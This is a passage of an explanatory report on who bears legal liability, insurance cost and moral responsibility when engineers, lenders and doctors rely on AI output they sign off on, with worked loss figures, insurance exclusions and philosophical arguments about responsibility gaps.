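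A vendor that builds its application on another company's model may not be able to afford to accept much liability. A&O Shearman calls such companies the "squeezed middle". If a vendor accepts $600,000 of liability to win a customer, but can recover only $100,000 under its own contract with the model's maker, it has to bear the other $500,000 itself.

### Dividing a $2 million loss

Suppose the building's owner loses $2,000,000, and a court finds the firm 70% responsible and the vendor 30%. The vendor's licence with the firm caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $24,000. These figures are invented, and in practice the vendor may not be liable to the owner at all.

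Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the entire $2,000,000 from either the firm or the vendor. The owner will probably choose the firm, which it hired and which has insurance. The vendor's 30% share would be $600,000, but the cap limits what the firm can recover from the vendor to $24,000, so the firm bears $1,976,000.

Suppose the firm also has insurance with a $1,000,000 limit above a $50,000 deductible, the part of a claim that the firm pays before the insurance applies. The insurer pays $1,000,000, and the firm pays the remaining $976,000. If the policy excludes claims involving AI, the firm pays the full $1,976,000.

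Under proportionate liability, each party owes the owner only its own share. The firm owes $1,400,000, and the owner has to pursue the vendor for the other $600,000.

| Rule | Firm's insurance | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Covers the claim | $24,000 | $1,000,000 | $976,000 |
| Joint and several | Excludes AI | $24,000 | $0 | $1,976,000 |
| Proportionate | Covers the claim | Up to $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
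| Proportionate | Excludes AI | Up to $600,000 | $0 | $1,400,000 |

The vendor could owe 25 times as much under proportionate liability, because the owner never agreed to the licence that contains the cap. But if the vendor is bankrupt or owes the owner no duty, the owner loses the $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the firm would bear that risk instead.

English courts generally apply joint and several liability, but engineers and architects can avoid it with a net contribution clause, which limits what they owe the client to their fair share. In the US, Florida has mostly abolished joint and several liability for negligence, while Texas keeps it for defendants who are more than 50% responsible, so the firm in this example would still owe the full amount in Texas.

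Whether the cap limits a contribution claim depends on the contract and the jurisdiction. The 1978 Act leaves in force any contract term that expressly regulates or excludes contribution. The firm would therefore struggle to avoid a licence term that caps "all claims, including claims for contribution", but it could dispute a vaguer cap. English law also requires caps in a business's standard terms to be reasonable. If the cap did not apply, the firm could recover the full $600,000.

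The firm's own insurance limit matters even more. In a survey by ACEC (2026), the trade body for US engineering companies, 18% of 366 member firms had a limit of about $1 million per claim and 39% had about $2 million. With a $2 million limit and the same deductible, the firm in the example would pay no more than $50,000 of the owner's loss.

The example leaves out legal fees, which in many US policies come out of the same limit as damages. If the firm's defence cost $200,000, only $800,000 of a $1,000,000 limit would be left for the owner, and the firm would bear $1,176,000.

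If the lender's own staff built the loan-pricing model, liability insurance would not normally pay for the lender's $1.2 million loss, because it covers claims by other people. If an outside firm built the model, the lender's claim against that firm would raise the same questions as the owner's claim against the engineers.

### What clients put in their contracts

Some owners of public infrastructure now include AI clauses in engineering contracts, according to about two of the 21 people the ACEC Research Institute interviewed. The clauses may specify acceptable uses, require the firm to disclose its use of AI or get approval, or restrict AI on sensitive projects, but they rarely ban it. So few reports are thin evidence of how common the clauses are, and most of the public owners interviewed cared more about results than about tools.

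An AI clause can make the firm liable even if it was not negligent. If the contract requires the owner's approval before the firm uses AI, and the engineer uses the connection tool without asking, the firm has broken the contract no matter how carefully the engineer checked the output. The owner must still show that the breach caused its loss, perhaps by proving that it would have refused permission and that engineers working without the tool would have designed the joint correctly.

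Promising that AI-assisted work will contain no errors is especially risky for a firm. Professional liability insurance covers negligence, and NSPE warns engineers that it does not cover promises of perfect work. In 2025, ACEC and two other professional bodies asked insurers which contract terms could affect an engineer's cover, and several insurers named guarantees and any standard of care higher than the profession's usual one. So a firm that made a promise like the wind-farm contractor's could owe money that its insurance doesn't cover.

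A firm can also limit its liability in its contracts with clients, and some of the same insurers offer lower premiums to firms that do. If the firm had capped its liability to the owner at $1,000,000, the owner would have to recover any loss above that amount from the vendor or bear it.

### Does engineers' insurance cover AI errors?

Many policies do not mention AI. If an engineer is negligent and the policy does not exclude AI, the insurer may have to pay as it would for any other careless design. The insurance industry calls this "silent" cover. Of the 16 insurers and agencies in ACEC's survey, 12 had last updated their standard policy for architects and engineers at least four years earlier, before ChatGPT came out. The main text of those policies therefore probably does not mention AI, though an insurer can exclude it in an endorsement, a separate page that changes the policy's terms.

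Insurers in general are moving away from silent cover, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. Each insurer can decide whether to use the main form, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026).

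These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover accidents such as a visitor tripping over a cable. Engineering firms' general liability policies usually exclude design errors already, so Verisk's forms would probably change little for the engineer who sealed the schedule. The forms could matter more to the fabricator or the vendor.

The forms may also be unclear about which tools they exclude. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the forms' definition, which covers systems that are trained on data and can "create content or responses". A chatbot that writes a connection schedule clearly fits, and a model that only predicts whether a joint will fail might fit too, if a prediction counts as a response.

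The greater threat to professionals is an exclusion that W.R. Berkley, a large US insurer, introduced in 2025 for policies that include errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion applies to the use or development of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A firm could therefore lose its cover because a subcontractor used AI without telling it. Berkley also insures engineers, but it is not clear whether their policies contain this exclusion.

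The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a similar exclusion from an actual policy, which applies to any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. Under that wording, an engineer who recalculated all 200 connections in the schedule and still missed an error could have no cover, because an AI tool wrote the first draft. The exclusion also applies to defence costs, so the firm might have to pay its own lawyers even if it won.

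This does little to encourage careful work, because a firm loses its cover however thoroughly it checks the output. Haynes Boone stresses that policyholders can negotiate such terms. A firm could ask its insurer to exclude only AI output that no licensed engineer had reviewed, which would reward checking.

Insurers and their customers will probably dispute what these exclusions mean. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* points out that the people who sell, buy and interpret insurance rarely understand what happens inside an AI system. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. If a policy excluded only errors "caused by" AI, and nobody could tell whether the tool had specified three bolts or a technician had typed three instead of four, the insurer might have to pay. If the policy excluded any claim involving AI, the insurer would not have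 to prove which of the two caused the error.

Nobody seems to know how many insurers will adopt the exclusions. A Verisk executive who helped write them told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were using them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects some version to appear quickly in most types of insurance, but says broad exclusions could drive customers away. Competition may be protecting engineers for now, as all 16 respondents in ACEC's survey said they were trying to gain market share.

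### When the claim arrives years later

Engineers' policies normally cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the engineer did the work. A firm could design the connections in 2026, under a policy that doesn't mention AI, and face a claim in 2031, under a policy that excludes it. The firm would then have no cover for the old design. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* notes that a claim can come long after the incident.

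A firm that discovers a problem early can protect itself by reporting it to its insurer. All 16 respondents in ACEC's survey let policyholders report a circumstance that might lead to a claim, and assign any later claim to the policy in force at the time of the report. The firm should therefore report the second weak connection in the steel schedule as soon as it finds it, even though that joint held. If it waits until the policy has renewed with an AI exclusion, it may have to pay for any later failure itself.

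### New AI policies

Some insurers have started selling cover for AI instead of excluding it. Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* reports that AXA XL offers AI cover as an add-on to its cyber insurance. Cyber policies mainly cover data breaches and attacks on computer systems, so the add-on is unlikely to pay for an engineering error such as a weak joint.

Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that covers losses when an AI system's performance falls too far below the level the insurers initially assessed. This could help a lender whose pricing model deteriorates. But if a tool for designing structural connections undersized one joint in 100 when the insurers tested it and still does, its performance has not fallen, and a firm with this sort of policy might get nothing when one of those joints fails. Engineers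 would still need their ordinary professional cover.

### What insurers ask engineering firms

According to NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025), most insurers of architects and engineers did not yet consider a firm's use of AI when deciding whether to insure the firm or what to charge. But they had begun asking firms how they supervise and review AI-assisted work, and several expected to add questions about data sources, copyright and quality control. They also advised firms to write policies on how employees may use AI and who approves and documents that use.

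Insurers' attitudes may have hardened since then. *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026* (Araullo, 2026) describes a survey in which 73% of 15 leading insurers of US architects and engineers planned modest price rises. They cited AI as one reason, along with the economy and the rising cost of claims. An underwriter at Westfield Specialty told *Business Insurance* that the company used to ask only whether and how a customer used AI. It now also asks which models the customer uses, how it chose them, and what checks make the results accurate and verifiable.

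Those questions are mostly about justifying the work, not explaining the process. The ACEC Research Institute's interviewees similarly wanted firms to document their engineering judgment, not every exchange with an AI tool. The institute recommends that firms regularly review whether their insurance still matches how they use AI.

The answers need to be accurate, because an insurer can reduce or refuse a later payment if one is false. Suppose a UK firm says that its engineers recalculate every connection, but they check only a random sample of 20. If the mistake was not deliberate or reckless, and the insurer would have charged £25,000 instead of £20,000 had it known, the Insurance Act 2015 allows it to pay only 80% of the claim. If the firm lied, the insurer can refuse to pay anything.

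## Is it fair to hold the person who signs responsible?

It is usually fair to make the person who signed the work answer for it, but blaming them or taking away their licence is fair only if they had a reasonable chance to find the error or refuse to sign. An engineer who runs a small practice normally has that chance, but an employee who reviews AI output at a pace someone else sets may not.

### The case for the signer's responsibility

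There are four main arguments for holding the engineer who sealed the steel schedule responsible. The engineer chose to use the tool. They could have checked the output or refused to seal it. Clients pay engineers, and states license them, to stand behind their work. And a clear rule about who is responsible gives the signer a reason to be careful.

Choosing the tool matters least in deciding whether it is fair to hold the signer responsible. The engineer in a large firm may not have chosen it, and the analyst may have had no say in the lender's decision to let an AI system build its pricing model. But an engineer who reviews a junior colleague's calculations probably didn't hire the colleague either, and in both cases the engineer chose to sign.

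Whether it is fair to hold the signer responsible depends mostly on whether they could have checked the work or refused to sign. Suppose an engineer has to sign off on 200 connections, two of which are weak, and recalculating each one by hand takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take 50 hours, but the employer allows two eight-hour days, which is enough for 64. If the engineer picks those 64 at random, the chance of including at least one weak connection is only about 54%. A conventional program could check all 200 in time, but only if the employer provides one.

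An engineer who runs out of time can refuse to seal the schedule. NSPE's code of ethics requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property. An engineer who refuses might lose their job, but that risk is worth taking when a joint failure might kill someone. The employer who set the deadline still deserves a large share of the blame.

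The analyst has less support for refusing to sign, because no licensing board would back the refusal. Another month of testing might not show whether the model was sound, so it is hard to know when refusing would be justified.

One argument for holding the signer responsible is that licensing is a bargain. States let only licensed engineers seal documents, so engineers can charge for doing it, and in return they accept responsibility. The bargain becomes less fair to engineers if AI lowers fees faster than it lowers risk. Suppose a firm used to charge $20,000 for a connection schedule and now charges $5,000 because AI drafts it, but a collapse would still cost $2 million. If the $5,000 doesn't cover a proper check, the client is mainly paying the engineer to take the blame.

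Holding signers responsible gives them an incentive to check the work, and this works well when they can act on that incentive. An engineer who fears losing a licence will recalculate the bolts. But suppose the AI tool has a fault that affects one unusual joint shape, which the vendor could fix once for $50,000. If signers bear all the responsibility, 300 firms might each spend $1,000 a year guarding against the fault, or $300,000 a year in total, and the vendor would have little reason to fix it.

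### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes the best-known argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some AI errors. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible for one that doesn't. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and can therefore control it.

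A machine that learns has no such manual. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is costly. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted the delay. If responsibility requires control, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough, holding either responsible would be unjust.

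In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify the machine's output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, because if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. His argument is reasonable for such a clinic but wrong for the steel schedule. Checking a bolted joint takes less time than designing one, so the tool can be useful even if an engineer checks everything it produces.

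Matthias's argument is stronger where supervision is impossible for economic reasons, or because the machine works too fast or has information its operator lacks. A manager who has to approve 500 AI-generated loan prices a day is in roughly this position. But whoever decided to set prices that way controlled how many loans to risk before the first results came in. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warning of its dangers. A similar argument applies to a lender that uses one without proper limits.

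Other philosophers deny that the gap exists or that it is always bad. Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can extend to new technologies. This view is plausible for some responses to a mistake, such as demanding a correction or withdrawing the tool. It is less helpful to the injured worker, because a connection-design tool cannot apologise or pay compensation.

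Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. The argument concerns tragic choices, where every option wrongs someone and handing the decision to a machine could spare a person the burden of making it. It does not extend to ordinary engineering decisions, such as whether to use three bolts or four.

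### The moral crumple zone

A different worry is that people will find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they may have had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

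One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but so had the people who designed the control room and the managers who ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter.

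In 2009 the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. The plane crashed four minutes and twenty seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

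US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, much as a seal makes one engineer responsible for a design. Elish points out that the autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over in an emergency. AI vendors divide the work in a similar way when they tell professionals to check every output.

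The most recent case Elish discusses was unresolved when she wrote. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

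The engineer with the steel schedule has much more control than these operators had, because sealing a document is not an emergency, the engineer can do the calculation without the tool, and nothing happens until the engineer signs. The operators are more like an employee who must approve hundreds of AI outputs a day and whose employer describes this as human oversight. Reviewers miss errors in AI output so often that this employee will almost certainly put their name to some.

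Elish does not think every automated system creates a crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. It showed the technician an error message suggesting that it had not delivered the dose. The manufacturer was blamed, partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish also limits her claim to how people perceive blame and doesn't examine liability law. But public perception can influence official reports, and people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights.

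### Many hands, and the computer as scapegoat

Elish builds on the work of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Each has a counterpart in earlier cases:

| Barrier | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Many people contribute, so nobody seems responsible | A model maker, a vendor, an engineer and a fabricator all help to produce one weak joint |
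| Developers treat bugs as unavoidable | Timberline knew about the bug in its bidding software before Mortenson ordered it |
| People blame the computer | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions |
| Companies own software without accepting liability for it | Vendors cap their liability at a year's fees |

Making one person sign deals well with two of these barriers. The injured worker knows whom to ask, however many people contributed, and the signer cannot blame the computer.

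Having someone sign doesn't fix bugs or remove liability caps, and could make both worse by giving vendors less reason to improve. Elish notes that Nissenbaum also discussed the Therac-25, as an example of how having many programmers and executives involved can obscure the responsibility of key individuals. The technicians who ran the machine were easy to identify, but questioning them would not have fixed the software.

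### Owing answers without deserving blame

Holding the person who signs responsible is less unfair if someone can owe an answer without being guilty. Philosopher Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* starts from a well-known example in which a lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to ask what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply.

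Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. They can answer simply by saying that they did their best and that the failure was beyond their control. Kiener also distinguishes answering from explaining. A driver, for example, does not have to give a sophisticated account of an accident to answer for it. North Carolina's rule on responsible charge makes a similar distinction.

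On this view, AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. The engineer and the vendor's programmers, testers and managers may all owe the worker an answer. Kiener sees a dilemma because nobody has the means to hold all of them to account, but singling out one would be arbitrary and unjust.

His proposed solution suits sealed engineering work particularly well. People can volunteer to take responsibility, and others may then fairly question them first. An engineer's seal is a promise to take responsibility, made before anything has gone wrong. The analyst's signature is a weaker promise if the lender required it as a condition of the job.

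Kiener's argument is about morality, not about who should pay the worker's medical bills. He suggests that a good system of answering might remove much of the need for blame, though he accepts that blame may be appropriate if the answers reveal fault. Such a system will be hard to achieve as long as honest answers can become evidence in a lawsuit and insurers often advise engineers to say as little as possible.

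### How do ordinary people assign blame?

The most relevant experiment is about doctors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked about 1,300 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were randomly assigned to different versions of the story, and then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The percentages below are those who sided with the patient:

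| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how rarely it misses things | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and jurors learned how often it raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Overruling an AI that turned out to be right made the radiologist look much worse. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave little or no protection compared with using no AI. Telling people about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, though the effect was clear only for the brain bleed.

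This applies best to an engineer who designs the connections conventionally and then runs an AI tool to look for mistakes. If the tool flags joint 143, the engineer ignores the warning, and the joint fails, a jury would probably react much as these participants did. The engineer would want a record of why they rejected the warning and of how many of the tool's other warnings had been false.

The study is weaker evidence about the steel schedule, where the AI produced the work and the engineer was supposed to check it. A radiologist can miss a faint shadow despite looking carefully, but a short calculation would have exposed the weak joint, so jurors might be less forgiving of the engineer. The participants also read only a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. In England a judge would decide the case, and many of the people deciding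 it before a licensing board would be engineers.

Research on cars gives Elish's argument some support. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. When a tool proposes a weak joint and an engineer fails to catch it, both have also made mistakes.

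### When explanations make the signer more liable

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, use a simple mathematical model to argue that signers could become more liable if AI tools explained their answers. The model compares two imaginary medical systems, an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without explanation and an "AI Colleague" that explains itself fully.

A doctor who accepts a wrong answer from the Oracle shares the liability with the manufacturer or may escape it altogether, while one who overrules a right answer bears all of it. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time, the full liability is $1 million, and the doctor's share after accepting a wrong answer is $400,000. Always agreeing would cost the doctor an average of $120,000 per case (30% × $400,000), and always disagreeing would cost $700,000 (70% × $1 million). At these amounts, always agreeing costs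 the doctor less if the system is right more than about 29% of the time.

With the Colleague, the doctor could have noticed the bad reasoning, so there is no sharing. Always agreeing now costs 30% × $1 million, or $300,000. The doctor can do better by assessing each answer, but may miss an error or reject a correct answer. Wei and colleagues use these formulas:

- chance of catching an error = k × p × E
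- chance of rejecting a correct answer = (1 − k) × (1 − p × E)

Suppose the system's accuracy (p) is 0.7, the quality of its explanations (E) is 1, and the doctor's diligence (k) is 0.8, where the maximum for each is 1. The doctor then catches 56% of the system's errors and rejects 6% of its correct answers. The final decision is wrong in 17.4% of cases, at an average cost to the doctor of $174,000.

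The patients are much better off, because always agreeing with the system would have been wrong in 30% of cases. But the doctor's expected bill has risen from $120,000 to $174,000. A doctor who cared only about liability would choose the opaque system, while the manufacturer would rather sell the explainable one. Wei and colleagues conclude that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explainability matters more to its manufacturer than further accuracy, because explainability moves responsibility to the doctor.

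They think this is mostly good because it encourages doctors to use their own judgment. With a perfect explanation, the doctor does better by assessing each answer than by always agreeing if k is above 0.5. If E is only 0.3, k has to be about 0.9.

These results come from assumed payoffs, and some of the assumptions are doubtful. In the Oracle case, the model compares always agreeing with always disagreeing, but an engineer can calculate a joint and disagree only when the numbers are wrong. The model also assumes that agreeing with an opaque system is a good excuse, which Bernstein's participants mostly did not accept. The formula assumes that errors become easier to catch as the system becomes more accurate and explains itself better, but in practice rarer errors may be harder to catch, and in some experiments explanations made people accept more wrong answers.

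If explanations raise the care that courts expect without helping people find errors, they only add to the signer's liability. A vendor could attach ten pages of reasoning to each of the 200 connections. No engineer could read 2,000 pages in two days, but the vendor could say that all the warning signs were in those pages.

Wei and colleagues limit this shift by arguing that the manufacturer could be solely liable if the explanation does not match how the system reached its answer and a careful doctor could not have noticed. That seems fair, but someone would have to prove the mismatch, which may be as hard as explaining the output.

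### Licensing the people who build AI

Some reformers want to hold the people who build AI tools responsible in the same way as signers. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring engineers to have a licence to build commercial AI products. They would complete standardised training, prove their competence, follow mandatory technical and ethical standards, and risk losing their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum standard of care. By contrast, the RISE Act would shield many developers from claims over professional work.

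Sharma's main example is the early COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients and predicting the spread of the virus. They built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, though hospitals were already using some. Sharma argues that consumers and regulators cannot see inside an AI system to judge whether it is good, so it is better to influence engineering decisions while engineers are making them. A licence would also give engineers a reason to resist an employer who wanted to release a product too early.

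The most serious objection is that a licence needs an agreed body of knowledge to test. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers because it thought licensing was premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The US later introduced a licensing exam for software engineers, but ended it in 2019 after 81 people had taken it. AI changes faster than most software, so a standard that takes three years to write could be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

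It is also unclear who would sign. One engineer can be in responsible charge of 200 connections, but hundreds of people build a large language model, using a vast amount of text that nobody has read in full. Making one of those people sign for the whole model could create another moral crumple zone, this time inside the AI company. A licence also doesn't guarantee that its holder will resist pressure or check the work, as the Hyatt engineers showed.

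NSPE's position is narrower, because it would apply the standards of engineering licensure only to people who build or oversee safety-critical AI. This avoids licensing everyone who works on a chatbot. The connection-design tool would be an obvious candidate for these standards, but many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so legislators might have to narrow those exemptions first. The engineer might also have used a general chatbot that nobody built for structural design, and its makers could reasonably deny that it was safety-critical. The loan-pricing model would probably fall outside the proposal, since it threatens nobody's physical safety. NSPE, whose members are professional engineers, also has an interest in widening the work that requires a licence.

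A more modest approach is for the signing engineer to demand more from the vendor. Steve Yates, an engineer writing in NSPE's *The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), describes an accident at an Australian coal mine in 2023. The driverless trucks had lost their network connection, so an excavator operator climbed out of his cab. As he was returning, the connection came back, and a truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt.

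Yates advises engineers who specify or seal designs containing autonomous AI to ask what controls the machine when the network fails, and to document it as a finding if the vendor has no specification for this. Yates also advises them to require records of what the system decided, which data and model it used, and under whose authority it acted. These demands would make it easier to trace a fault to the vendor, but they also give the signer more to check, and a small firm may have no power to insist on them. Its engineer would have to decide whether to seal the design without the records or turn down the job.
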